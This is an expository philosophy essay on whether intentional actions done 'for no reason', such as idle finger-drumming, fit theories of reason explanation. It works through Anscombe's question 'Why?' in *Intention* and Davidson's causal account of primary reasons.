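# Asking for an agent's reason when there is none: reason explanation and actions done for no reason

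## The problem and the distinctions it needs

The philosophy of action studies what it is for someone to do something, as opposed to having it happen to them. Since the 1950s much of the field has worked with the idea that the things people do intentionally are the things their reasons can explain. A woman runs along a platform because her train is about to leave. Her reason is that the train is about to leave, and an explanation that cites it is a reason explanation. Her sneezing on the way has no such explanation. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. From 1963 Donald Davidson argued that an agent's reasons cause the movements that count as actions.

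Some actions fit this idea badly. Lilian O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, uses idle drumming as an example of something a person can do intentionally while seeing little appeal in it. Suppose the woman catches her train, sits down at a table and drums her fingers on it. She knows she is drumming, controls the movement and can stop when she likes, so it isn't a twitch. The passenger opposite asks why she is doing it, and she truthfully answers "no reason". She isn't practising a rhythm, warming her hands or trying to annoy anyone.

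Her answer brings three claims into conflict, each of which looks reasonable alone:

1. Every intentional action is open to reason explanation.
2. Agents perform some intentional actions for no reason.
3. An action is open to reason explanation only if there is a reason to cite.

If the drumming is what it seems to be, it is an intentional action done for no reason, as claim 2 allows. It is open to reason explanation by claim 1, so there must be a reason to cite by claim 3, but there is none. Any two of the claims are consistent, so giving up any one resolves the contradiction.

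Denying claim 1 means accepting that some intentional actions lie outside reason explanation, as O'Brien does. Denying claim 2 means holding that the drummer had a reason after all, however slight, as Davidson did. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023) point out in *Notes to Action* that he read "no reason" as "no further reason", which left open the possibility of defining intentional action as action for a reason. Denying claim 3 means holding that reason explanation can be appropriate even when there is nothing to cite. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Keshav Singh attributes a view of this sort to Anscombe, on which her question "Why?" applies even in some cases where someone does not act for a reason.

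### Three kinds of reason

The word "reason" has several meanings, and the drummer may lack a reason in only one of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way distinguish kinds of reason by the questions they answer. A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. An agent's reason, also called a motivating reason, is the consideration in the light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why someone acted, even if it was not the agent's reason.

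One of their examples concerns a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. But the minister is corrupt, and the reason that moves her is that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If we add that she was exhausted that week, and that her scruples would have stopped her after a night's sleep, then her exhaustion helps to explain what she did. But she would not count it as a point for or against the tax.

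The same distinctions apply to the drummer. Her fingers may be stiff and the exercise may do them good, though this never crossed her mind. The journey may also have made her restless, which would explain the drumming. Neither fact would be her reason for drumming. Alvarez makes the same point in *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* (2008) about people who do something simply because they feel like it. The feeling is the reason why they do it, but not their reason for doing it. "No reason" is therefore compatible with a full explanation of the drumming in terms of mood, habit or nerves. Claim 3 must then be about the agent's reason, because if any explanatory reason would do, the drummer's restlessness would be enough and the conflict would disappear.

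How often people act for no reason also depends on how broadly "agent's reason" is defined. Alvarez and Way leave out goals, desires and emotions because these are not considerations in the light of which anyone acts, though they admit that this usage is somewhat stipulative. O'Brien uses the phrase far more broadly, to cover anything the agent could cite to let another person see the point or appeal of the action, including desires, intentions, policies, social rules and overall ends. The drummer is a useful test because she can offer no reason even in O'Brien's sense.

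### "Intentional" and "under a description"

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose under at least one description. Singh explains this qualification with the example of a man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer. Asked why he is spraying the lawn, he says he wants to kill the weeds, but he is astonished to be asked why he is spraying grass killer on it. His action is intentional under the description "spraying the lawn" but not under the description "spraying grass killer on the lawn". Whether an agent acts for a given reason also depends on how the action is described. The man sprayed the lawn for the reason that it would kill the weeds, but saying that he put grass killer on it for that reason would suggest that he knowingly chose a means that would ruin his lawn.

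The drummer may be keeping another passenger awake without realising it. If he asks why she is keeping him awake, she can truthfully reply "I didn't know I was", which denies that she was doing that on purpose. "No reason" concedes that she is drumming on purpose and denies only that she has a reason for it. So the three claims have to be about actions under the descriptions that make them intentional, and an answer of "no reason" also has to be tied to a particular description. A percussionist may have a good reason to practise on the table but none for starting with the left hand.

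One way to avoid the difficulty is to define "intentional" so that the drumming does not qualify. Alvarez treats the matter as largely one of definition. If "intentionally" means knowingly and voluntarily, then doodling on the phone and crossing one's legs are typically intentional, though borderline, because people sometimes hardly notice that they are doing them. If it means "for a reason", they are not intentional, and claim 2 is false by definition. Alvarez adopts the latter definition for the purposes of her 2008 essay and calls such actions voluntary. The stipulation is legitimate, but voluntary drumming still differs from a twitch, and the agent's reason cannot explain the difference because the agent has none. Ulrike Heuer (2014), in *Intentions and the Reasons for Which We Act*, proposes a kind of control that could explain it, one that makes it possible for agents to modify what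 they are doing in the light of reasons. A person can have that control even when she has no reason for what she is doing.

### Two senses of "apt"

To say that reason explanation is apt for an action, or that the action is open to it, can mean two things. It can mean that it is proper to ask for the agent's reason, because the question is a sensible one to put to this agent about this doing. It can also mean that a reason explanation of the action would be true. In the drummer's case these come apart. The passenger opposite made no blunder when he asked her why she was drumming, as he would have if he had asked for her reason for growing taller as a child. Yet every explanation that credits her with a reason is false. (Propriety here has nothing to do with manners. It may be tactless to ask a widower why he still lays two places at dinner, and he may have a reason all the same.)

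Anscombe came close to this distinction in a passage that Singh quotes, where she considers people who say "I don't know why I did it" about an action that seems to demand some special reason. She wrote that the question then "has and yet has not application". It applies because the person admits it as an appropriate question, but it does not apply because the answer is that there is no answer. Her remark contains both senses of "apt", but it does not cover a plain "no reason" about drumming, because she classed the actions she was considering as voluntary rather than intentional.

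Much of the conflict among the three claims comes from confusing these senses. If "open to reason explanation" means that a reason explanation would be true, claim 3 is close to a truism, and claim 1 means that agents have a reason for every intentional action, which contradicts claim 2. If the phrase means only that it is proper to ask for a reason, claims 1 and 2 are compatible, but claim 3 becomes doubtful, because people often ask to find out whether there was a reason. The three claims look equally attractive as long as a reader takes claim 1 to be about whether it is proper to ask and claim 3 to be about whether a reason explanation would be true.

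Even with the senses separated, anyone who saves claim 1 by reading it as a claim about asking needs to say why it is proper to ask the drummer for a reason she does not have. O'Brien's explanation is that adults with ordinary rational capacities usually act only when something recommends the action to them, so it is typically appropriate to ask them for their reasons. This does little to help the defender of claim 1, because it is just as appropriate to ask such adults for reasons for their beliefs, preferences, plans and failed attempts. If O'Brien is right, the question is proper because of the kind of agent the drummer is, and its being proper shows nothing distinctive about intentional action.

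### Two senses of individuation

The problem matters most for the view that reasons individuate actions. This view also has two versions, and the drummer example threatens one more than the other.

On one version, reasons make an event an action. Juan Piñeros Glasscock and Sergio Tenenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, introduce the issue by asking, with Wittgenstein, what remains when one subtracts the rising of an arm from the raising of it. If a sleeper's arm goes up because someone tickles him, he has not raised it. On Davidson's account, the missing factor is a desire and a belief that together explain and cause the movement. If such a factor makes a movement an action, every action must be done for a reason under some description, and one genuine case of drumming one's fingers for no reason is enough to refute the account.

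On the other version, reasons settle which action something is, given that it is an action. In *Action individuation* (2011), Chauncey Maher asks what makes one particular action different from another. In the usual example, from Davidson, a man moves his hand, flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Some philosophers count one action here, some count five, and others a number in between. Maher observes that all of them argue mainly from descriptive features, such as when and where an action happens and what it causes.

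Reasons offer a different basis for individuating actions. Christine Korsgaard's *Acting for a reason* (2008) finds in both Aristotle and Kant the view that what an agent chooses is an act for the sake of an end. This naturally suggests that raising an arm to vote and raising an arm to stretch are different actions, even if the movements match exactly. Idle drumming is a less serious problem for this idea than for Davidson's, because reasons could still distinguish the actions that have them, while something else, such as the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, distinguishes the rest. But reasons would then no longer individuate actions in general.

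Candace Vogler combines both versions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she uses Anscombe's "Why?" both to pick out intentional actions and to divide them into parts. Someone chopping nuts can answer "I'm making a salad", which shows that the chopping is a step towards a point at which the action is complete. The drumming has no such point and ends whenever the drummer stops.

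Maher's own proposal is easier to square with the drummer's case. He holds that normative features, namely what licenses an action and what it licenses in turn, individuate actions. One of these features is that the agent is the person others may ask for reasons for that particular action. The drummer is answerable in this way, although she has no reason to give. This feature requires that it be proper to ask her for a reason, not that a reason explanation of her action be true.

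### Cases that look alike

People say "no reason" in several situations, some of which don't challenge the three claims. "You had no reason to shout at him" is usually a complaint about normative reasons: the shouting was unjustified, even if the person shouted for a reason. Josep Prades (2007), in *Acting without reasons*, describes a man who takes the train from Barcelona to Girona to have dinner with his wife, although she is not expecting him and a friend's life depends on his staying. In Prades's view, the man acts for a reason without having any reason to act. A similar case, from Bernard Williams and discussed by Alvarez in an earlier version of *Reasons for Action*, involves a mistake. Someone orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol and ice. If he drinks it, he does so because he thinks it is gin and tonic. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be a reason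 or only an apparent one, but either way we can say what made drinking it attractive to him.

Forgetting a reason is also different from having had none. A man climbs the stairs to fetch his glasses and, on the landing, can't remember why he came. His reason still explains the climb, and the accurate answer if someone asks for it is "I can't remember".

Unconscious reasons are more contentious. Singh reports that many philosophers, influenced partly by psychological work on how people confabulate explanations of their own conduct, think agents often do not know the reasons for which they act. On that view, the drummer could sincerely say she has no reason and be wrong, because she might unconsciously want the passenger opposite to move. Anscombe disagreed. She held that a reason has to make sense of the action from the agent's own perspective, and that even a patient persuaded by psychoanalysis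 to accept something as his reason has not thereby discovered a reason that was there all along. The disagreement affects how many real cases of acting for no reason there are, but not the puzzle, which needs only one case in which the answer "no reason" is true as well as sincere.

The two remaining kinds of case do challenge the three claims. One is picking, in which someone selects one of several options when no reason favours it over the others. A shopper who needs tomatoes for supper faces two identical tins and takes the one on the left. She has a reason to take a tin, and a reason explanation of her taking a tin is true. She reached for the left-hand tin on purpose, but she has no reason to take it rather than the right-hand one. The claims conflict only when her action is described as taking the left-hand tin, and a defender of reason explanation can instead describe it as taking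 a tin. This reply is not available for the second kind of case, the drummer's. She is not drumming as a way of doing something else for which she has a reason, so a theory that can handle the shopper may still fail to account for her.

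## Anscombe, 1957: "no reason" as an answer to "Why?"

Anscombe had been a pupil of Ludwig Wittgenstein and was working at Oxford when she wrote *Intention*, a short book in 52 numbered sections. Rachael Wiseman's *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* connects the book with Anscombe's public opposition to Oxford's decision to give Harry Truman an honorary degree. In Wiseman's view, the debates over the degree convinced Anscombe that moral philosophers had lost sight of the question "What is she doing?", which they needed in order to judge anyone's acts. The first reviewers found the book hard. Kurt Baier called it baffling and admitted he would probably have given up if he had not agreed to review it. Philosophers still disagree about what kind of claim its central thesis is, and much of the disagreement concerns §§5 to 20.

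Anscombe proposes in §5 that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in "a certain sense". But people ask "Why?" about almost anything, and in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, Jeff Speaks (2004) separates three senses of the question. If someone says the cafeteria is serving french fries and we ask why, the answer may be what the sign said, which is evidence. If the lights go out and someone asks why, "We blew a fuse" gives a cause. If a man suddenly leaves a lecture and goes back to his office, "He needed more coffee" gives his reason, and this third sense is the one Anscombe means.

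Anscombe needs to say more than that intentional actions are those for which we can ask the agent's reason for acting, because this definition relies on the notions of "reason" and "action", which are no clearer than "intentional". An answer to "Why?" about something a person did also doesn't always give a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers such a question, but it doesn't give the speaker's reason for knocking the cup over. Anscombe therefore starts with the answers by which people show that the question about their reason does not apply.

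### Refusing the question

The simplest of these answers is "I was not aware I was doing that", which the man with the grass killer could have given. In Anscombe's own example, a man is sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. If he didn't know whose it was, he can refuse the question why he is sawing Smith's plank, but not the question why he is sawing. The refusal has to be truthful, because if he did know, denying it does not make his sawing Smith's plank any less intentional.

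People can also know what their bodies are doing only by observation. Speaks imagines a patient in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. It would be a mistake to ask her reason for making the movement, even though she is aware of it. Anscombe contrasts this with the way people usually know the position of their limbs, without having to infer, for example, from a tingle in the knee that it is bent. She holds that agents know their own intentional actions without observation too, and some later philosophers treat this knowledge, rather than the question "Why?", as the real test of intentional action. In *Anscombe II*, a set of lecture notes on the book, Richard Holton asks whether the sense of where one's limbs are isn't itself a form of perception, and so of observation.

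Involuntary movement is a second ground for refusing the question. "Involuntary" needs explaining as much as "intentional" does, so in §8 Anscombe finds a class of involuntary movements that she can describe without using either word. A person's whole body sometimes jerks as he is falling asleep. He knows that he jerked without having to look, but he can only speculate about the cause, as a bystander might. By contrast, a man who jumps backwards when a crocodile leaps and barks at him knows the cause as directly as he knows the movement. He saw and heard the crocodile, but he did not need to observe that it made him jump.

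Jumping back from a crocodile still isn't intentional, so Anscombe needs a third kind of refusal, for answers that give only evidence or a mere cause. "The crocodile made me jump" gives what she calls a mental cause, which is something a person saw, heard, felt or thought that produced what he did or felt. A mental cause can involve a mistake, as when a child in one of her examples becomes afraid of some red stuff on the stairs after mishearing a remark by the nurse. Answers that give evidence are clearest with statements about the future. In an example from Speaks, a student announces that she is going to fail an exam, and someone asks her why. Her statement was a prediction if she replies that she has failed every other exam, and an expression of intention if she replies that she wants to annoy her parents.

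Commentators sort these cases slightly differently. Singh counts an answer that states a mental cause as a refusal, while Holton lists mental causes among the cases in which the question applies. Anscombe's summary in §16 supports Singh, because she denies that "Why?" has the special sense when the answer states a cause, including a mental one. On that view, the man who jumped has answered a question about the cause of his jump, not about his reason for it.

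Answers that give reasons can mention the past ("he killed my brother"), interpret the action ("out of friendship") or mention something in the future ("to fetch my camera"). A past event is a reason, and not just a mental cause, if the agent thinks of it as good or bad and of his own action as doing good or harm. Anscombe admits that reasons and causes are sometimes hard to tell apart, as they can be in "I put it down because he told me to".

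### "For no particular reason"

The drummer's answer fits none of these descriptions. She doesn't deny knowing that she is drumming, and she gives no evidence, cause or reason. In §17, in a passage Holton quotes, Anscombe considers similar answers: "I just thought I would", "It was an impulse", "For no particular reason", "I was just doodling". Anscombe does not count them as refusals. The question still applies, just as a question about how much money someone has in his pocket applies when the answer is "None".

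The comparison helps to explain what "applies" means. If a man in swimming trunks without pockets is asked how much money is in his pocket, he will reject the question because he has no pocket. If he has an empty pocket, "None" is the right answer and tells the questioner what she wanted to know. Saying "I wasn't aware I was drumming" is like rejecting the question, and saying "no reason" is like answering "None". The drummer who says "no reason" accepts that her drumming is the kind of thing that could have had a reason, and reports that it has none. O'Brien rejects the comparison, arguing that zero is an amount of money while "no reason" does not give a reason.

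On Anscombe's account, then, the drummer differs from the man who jerks as he falls asleep, although neither has a reason to cite. The definition Speaks derives from her refusals can lose this difference. It says that a person acts intentionally if and only if he knows without observation both what he is doing and what is causing it. Taken strictly, this excludes the drummer if she cannot say what set her fingers going, even though Speaks recognises that Anscombe allows for intentional actions done for no reason. Anscombe is more careful in her own summary of §8, where she describes the involuntary movements as ones for which "there is no room" for non-observational knowledge of the cause. There is room for such knowledge in the drummer's case, even if she has none, because if she had been keeping time to a tune in her head, she would have known that without observing herself. The sleeper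 could never have known the cause of his jerk in that way.

Speaks's definition also counts some unintentional behaviour as intentional. Someone who is drunk or dizzy can feel himself falling, and feel that dizziness is making him fall, without falling intentionally. Anscombe can reply that "I was dizzy" states a mere cause, which her third refusal covers. But this reply depends on telling reasons from causes, which the question "Why?" was supposed to help us do, so she may not have escaped the circle she warned of in §5. How much that matters depends on whether she was offering a definition.

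### The green books on the roof

"No reason" is a possible answer to the question, but not always an acceptable one. In §18 Anscombe imagines a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. Asked why, he says that he had no particular reason. Unless he is joking or trying to mystify people, his answer is unintelligible because, as Anscombe sums it up, "we cannot understand the man who says it". This is so even though everyone knows what the words mean and no rule of language forbids them.

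The man who covers his roof with books and answers "no reason" has not refused the question. A neighbour who sees the books has better grounds for asking than the passenger opposite the drummer had. Nobody could suppose that the man acted unawares, since he had to sort the books by colour, carry them up and lay them out. By any ordinary standard he did it on purpose. So §18 limits when "no reason" makes sense as an answer, not which actions are intentional.

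Anscombe gives no rule for when the answer is acceptable, but the contrast with drumming suggests part of one. Drumming takes no planning and little effort, and people often do it idly. Arranging green books on a roof takes many steps, and most of them have reasons of their own. The man fetches a ladder to reach the roof, and he leaves the red books on the shelf because they aren't green. These reasons all depend on his wanting the finished arrangement, so it is very odd that he should have no reason for wanting it. He could make himself intelligible by saying "I wanted to see what they looked like from the hill", because a reason can be silly and still let others understand him.

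It does not follow that nobody could do such a thing for no reason. The man's answer might be true even though others cannot understand him. Singh remarks that actions done for no reason are "still in some sense intelligible" on Anscombe's view, because the question "Why?" applies to them. If the green-books man is telling the truth, his action must be intelligible only in a weak sense. It would belong to a class of things that people can usually explain, but nobody, including him, could explain it.

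After §18, Anscombe can identify the question "Why?" by the range of answers that give it application. These include answers about the past, interpretations and aims, as well as "no particular reason" where that answer is intelligible. In a remark O'Brien quotes, she acknowledges that these answers are "more extensive in range than the answers which give reasons for acting".

### If "no reason" were the only answer

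In §19 Anscombe argues that intentional actions, including idle ones, share no inner ingredient that makes them intentional. Speaks reconstructs her argument roughly as follows. Suppose that some feature of the agent, present at the time, makes his movement intentional. The movement is intentional only under some description, such as "grasping the hammer". But whether it counts as grasping the hammer depends on his surroundings as well as on him, so it would be a coincidence if the inner feature fitted the description. Speaks thinks that the argument works only against features intrinsic to the agent. It leaves open that a movement is an intentional wave because an intention to greet someone caused it in the right way.

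If there is no such ingredient, the class of intentional actions has to be defined more by the question "Why?" In §20 Anscombe asks whether the question could still define the class in a world where people never acted with any further intention and never expressed intentions for the future. She first considers whether "intentional" might then describe a style of acting, as "sad" describes a look on someone's face. It could not, because the man with the saw is acting intentionally under one description and not under another, whereas a face is not sad under one description and cheerful under another.

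Her second argument is the more important one for the drummer. With the steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that the only answer anyone ever gave to "Why are you doing that?" was "I just am" or "For no particular reason".
2. Nobody would then cite a past wrong, a motive or an aim, so nothing would mark the question as one about reasons.
3. The remaining test for an intentional action would be that the person knew without observation what he was doing.
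4. Some involuntary movements, such as gasps, pass that test.
5. So nothing would distinguish intentional actions from gasps, and there would be neither this question "Why?" nor a concept of intentional action.

The third step is open to doubt. A person can stop drumming at will but cannot always stop a gasp, and this difference seems to remain even if nobody ever gives a reason. Anscombe's defender can reply that the relevant control is itself connected with reasons. Heuer's kind of control, for example, is an ability to respond to reasons. To resist the argument, someone would need to describe the control without mentioning reasons, perhaps as a bare ability to stop.

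Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some actions must have reasons, not that every action does. Similarly, nobody could ask how much money was in a pocket if money did not exist, but some pockets may still be empty. In §21 Anscombe criticises a similar error in Aristotle's argument for a final end of human action, which moves from the claim that every chain of reasons stops somewhere to the claim that there is one place where they all stop. She herself concludes that there can be intentional action only if some chains of reasons occur. She sets no minimum, and her argument is compatible with a community whose members do a great many things idly.

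Speaks objects that even this may be too strong. We can apparently imagine a world in which the only intentional action is an idle one. Even if nobody there had the concept of intentional action, it wouldn't follow that there was no intentional action. O'Brien makes a related point about acquiring the concept. Even if people can learn it only by asking for and giving reasons, that wouldn't show that actions done without reasons aren't intentional.

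Anscombe wrote in her table of contents that without other answers there would be no such thing as "our question 'Why?' or intentional action", but in the passage that O'Brien quotes, she claimed that the *concept* would not exist. Her argument supports the second claim better, because it concerns what people would need to draw a distinction. Speaks is right that Anscombe does not settle whether there could be anything to distinguish in a world where nobody could draw that distinction.

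### What kind of claim is it?

Speaks interprets the opening claim as a definition on which an action is intentional if and only if the question applies to it, and O'Brien reports that John Schwenkler does too. There seem to be exceptions in both directions. O'Brien points out that people give their reasons even for attempts that fail, so the question may apply where there is no successful intentional action. In the other direction, Speaks discusses someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and won't know whether he has succeeded until he checks. If he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally, though he could truthfully have denied knowing that he was doing so. Speaks concludes that Anscombe's way of marking off intentional actions fails, but he keeps a weaker principle from Kieran Setiya, that anyone who acts intentionally does at least one thing in the belief that he is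 doing it.

O'Brien considers a more modest claim, that the question applies to every intentional action, whether or not it applies to anything else. She presents the claim as inspired by Anscombe and does not insist that Anscombe held it. Failed attempts don't threaten it, but the carbon copies still do. The drummer is a counterexample only if "applies" means that there is a true answer giving her reason. Anscombe meant something weaker, as the comparison with the pocket shows.

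In *Why 'Why?'?*, Roger Teichmann (2022) denies that the question "Why?" supplies an analysis or definition of intentional action. An action can be intentional even if nobody asks about it. Nor does it have to be true that the agent would have given a suitable answer if asked, since, as Teichmann notes, animals can act intentionally but cannot answer. He proposes instead that our grasp of the intentional, and of related notions such as aim, plan and responsibility, is rooted in the language-game of asking people for their reasons and giving one's own. He stresses that the question is in the second person, addressed to the agent, whose own statement of her reasons has a certain priority over what others might say about them.

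Wiseman likewise takes *Intention* to describe how people use a concept, and thinks readers misunderstand it when they treat it as the first draft of a theory of action. Marie McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe’s Intention*, broadly agrees and traces many of the book's ideas to Wittgenstein. But she adds that Anscombe draws conclusions about the essential nature of intention that go beyond anything in his work.

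The book's publishing history provides a little evidence for the descriptive reading. In *Anscombe's Intentions*, Constantine Sandis finds that Anscombe opened §6 of the 1957 edition by undertaking to "justify" her proposed account, then changed the word to "clarify" in 1963. He considers this a substantial weakening. A single word cannot settle the matter, but the change is what one would expect of an author who did not think she was defending a theory.

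If Teichmann is right, a single idle action cannot refute Anscombe, because people who ask for reasons already know that the answer may be "none" and keep asking. The descriptive reading also fits the argument of §20, which is about what a practice requires. It is less satisfying to someone who wants to know what about the drummer makes this particular drumming an action, because the practice explains only how people came to distinguish drumming from gasping and how they apply the distinction.

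Singh argues that, for Anscombe, whoever acts for a reason acts intentionally, but an agent can also act intentionally for no reason. He admits that this may be controversial, because some remarks by Michael Thompson suggest that acting intentionally and acting for a reason coincide on her view. Section 17 strongly supports Singh. Anscombe says there that the question "Why?" still applies when the agent has no reason, which she could hardly have said if she thought that every intentional action had one. If Singh is right, Anscombe cannot hold that having a reason is what makes a movement an intentional action.

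## Davidson from 1963: reasons as what makes an event an action

Donald Davidson did want reasons to play this part. His paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" appeared in 1963, six years after *Intention*, and is the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In the paper's last sentence, he describes states of a person which, "because they are reasons as well as causes", make certain events into free and intentional actions. Many philosophers of the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, held that giving someone's reason makes sense of what he did, and that causes have no place in this kind of understanding. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of actions, but argued that a reason can explain an action only by causing it.

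### Primary reasons

On Davidson's account, a reason explains an action only if it shows us something the agent saw in the action, such as a feature he wanted or thought it his duty to bring about. The agent must have a favourable attitude, which Davidson calls a "pro attitude", towards actions of a certain kind, and must believe that what he is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair a primary reason. If someone flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, his primary reason consists of that desire and the belief that flipping the switch will turn on the light.

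The term "pro attitude" covers moral principles, tastes, economic prejudices, lifelong character traits and momentary whims. An agent can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking well of it. Davidson imagines a man who has a yen all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing, even when he gives in. Because the term is so broad, it is hard to find an action with no pro attitude behind it. The drummer is therefore a harder case to establish against Davidson than against someone who thinks that reasons must be good ones.

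The 1963 paper defends two theses about primary reasons. The first is that we understand how any reason explains an action if and only if we can see, at least in outline, what the primary reason was. For example, a man who leaves a cocktail party out of claustrophobia has a primary reason, because people want to get away from what they fear. The second thesis is that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

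Davidson argues for the causal thesis by pointing out that people often have reasons they do not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there. Either desire would make sense of his visit, but he went for the haircut. Davidson explains the difference by saying that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda did not. Philosophers who reject causal theories have to explain it another way, a demand now known as Davidson's Challenge. Some of them appeal to what Larry would have done if Gus had sold no soda, or if Larry's hair had already been short, and deny that the truth of these claims depends on causal relations between his mental states and his movements.

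The drummer could be in Larry's position. Suppose her fingers are stiff, she wants to loosen them, and she knows drumming would help. She may still be drumming idly, without thinking about her fingers. So someone can have a reason to make a movement, and make it, without acting for that reason.

Even when a primary reason causes what someone does, the person may not have done it intentionally, as Davidson showed in 1973. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he has not let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that a primary reason has to cause the action in the right way, and he despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

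### From explaining actions to picking them out

Davidson's 1963 paper is mainly about how reasons explain actions. In "Agency", published in 1971, he asks which events in a person's life are that person's actions, and he compares three ways he might spill his coffee. He might spill it on purpose, he might empty the cup on purpose thinking it holds tea, or someone might jiggle his hand. The spilling is his action in the first two cases. In the second, he does not intentionally spill coffee, but he does intentionally empty his cup, and these are the same event. Davidson therefore proposes that an event is a person's action if and only if it is intentional under some description.

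Joining this to the 1963 paper takes one more step, namely that an event is intentional under a description just when a primary reason explains it under that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Davidson never says this explicitly but considers it clearly his view. Speaks (2004), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, a set of lecture notes, states the theory of intentional action in similar terms. The combined view is:

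> An event *e* is an action of an agent *S* if and only if there is a description *d* of *e* such that
>
> (i) *S* has a pro attitude towards actions with some property *F*;
>
> (ii) *S* believes that *e*, under the description *d*, has *F*; and
>
> (iii) this attitude and this belief cause *e* in the right way.

The climber is a problem for the "if" in this formula, because his attitude and belief cause the movement but he does not act. The drummer is a problem for the "only if", which implies that every action has a primary reason. The two problems are independent, because even a perfect account of "the right way" would solve only the first.

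The words "some description" do let the formula cover the shopper and her identical tins. Her taking the left-hand tin has a primary reason when described as "taking a tin", so it counts as an action.

If the drummer's case is what it seems to be, there is no such description of her drumming. We can describe the event as moving her fingers, making a noise, drumming on the table or keeping the passenger opposite awake, but none of these descriptions picks out a feature that she favours and that moved her to act. According to the formula, the drumming is therefore not an action. It belongs with stumbling on the edge of a rug, one of Davidson's examples of something that merely happened to him.

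This verdict also affects whether we can credit the drummer with the effects of her drumming. Davidson says that once someone has acted, we can credit him with the effects of his action, including those he did not intend. If a naval officer presses a button to order tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he has sunk the *Bismarck*, but he has not if a wave knocks him off balance and he falls against the button. Without a primary reason, the drummer is in the position of the officer who falls, and she disturbs the passenger opposite only as a rattling window might. But the passenger would be right to think that she was keeping him awake, and not merely something happening to her.

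An objection by Harry Frankfurt, which Speaks quotes, suggests that the formula leaves out the agent's guidance of the movement. On a causal theory, actions differ from mere happenings in what came before them, so an action and a happening could be exactly alike while they are going on. Frankfurt thinks the difference is whether the agent is guiding the movement. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding it because he is ready to intervene. The drummer guides her fingers in this sense, since she would stop drumming to catch her cup if the train lurched and it slid towards her hand. Speaks suggests that a causal theorist could require the belief and desire to go on causing the movement for as long as it lasts. That may answer Frankfurt where there is a primary reason, but it cannot account for drumming that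 never had one.

A causal theorist could also distinguish actions from other events by their causes without requiring that every action be done for a reason. Many later causal theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the central role to intentions, partly because of an argument from Michael Bratman. Someone can want clean teeth and know that this requires a visit to the dentist, yet not set off until he intends to go. In the usual version of the theory, a desire and a belief produce the intention, which then produces the movement. But if an intention to drum could arise without such a desire and belief, the drumming would have the kind of cause that makes it an action and still be done for no reason. This proposal is harder to reconcile with Davidson's own later view of intention. As Speaks summarises it, to intend something is to judge without qualification that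 it is desirable, and it would be surprising if the drummer had judged drumming that way.

### "No further reason"

Davidson wrote in 1963 that when people answer "Why did you do it?" with "For no reason", they mean that there is no *further* reason: "no reason, in other words, besides wanting to do it". He says that the rest of his argument does not depend on this remark.

The reply gives the drummer a primary reason. She wants to drum her fingers and believes that moving them like this is drumming. Speaks considers a similar pair for someone who kicks a refrigerator. He wants to kick it and believes that moving his leg in a certain way will result in his kicking it. Speaks observes that this doesn't exactly fit the theory, and the drummer's case shows why. Her belief connects the finger movements with drumming, so it helps explain why she is moving her fingers like that. But the passenger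 opposite asked why she was drumming. Under that description, her primary reason is just a desire to drum and the belief that drumming is drumming. The formula requires a primary reason under at least one description, so it now counts the drumming as an action, but it is less clear whether the desire explains the drumming.

Three pages before this reply, Davidson says that we cannot explain what someone did merely by saying that the particular action appealed to him. We have to say what it was about the action that appealed. Davidson can argue that "She wanted to drum" meets this requirement, though it seems not to, because desires are general. Drumming with a different rhythm or for a different length of time would also have satisfied her desire. So the answer does mention a feature that appealed to her, which is that the action was a case of drumming, but that is the one feature the man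 had already mentioned in his question.

The reply works for every idle action only if anyone who acts intentionally must want to do what they are doing. But if so, mentioning the desire adds almost nothing. Davidson admits that "I wanted to turn on the light" gives minimal information as a reason for doing so. It implies that the action was intentional, and it tends to exclude other pro attitudes, such as a sense of duty. In the reply about "no reason", however, "wanting" covers all pro attitudes, including a sense of duty, so it excludes none of them. The passenger could already see that she was drumming on purpose, so he would learn nothing new from "because I wanted to".

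The desire could still be a cause, because a description of an event can guarantee that the event had a certain cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sunburn: a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though the sun is separate from the burn. Similarly, "intentional" might apply only to movements that a desire has caused. But we would stop calling a burn sunburn if we learned that it came from a lamp, and we don't treat drumming this way. We call the drummer's movements intentional because she knows that she is drumming, controls it and can stop, without first finding out whether a desire preceded it. Davidson could take her knowledge and control as evidence of a desire, but then they would be what distinguishes the drumming from a twitch, and we would infer the desire only after making that distinction.

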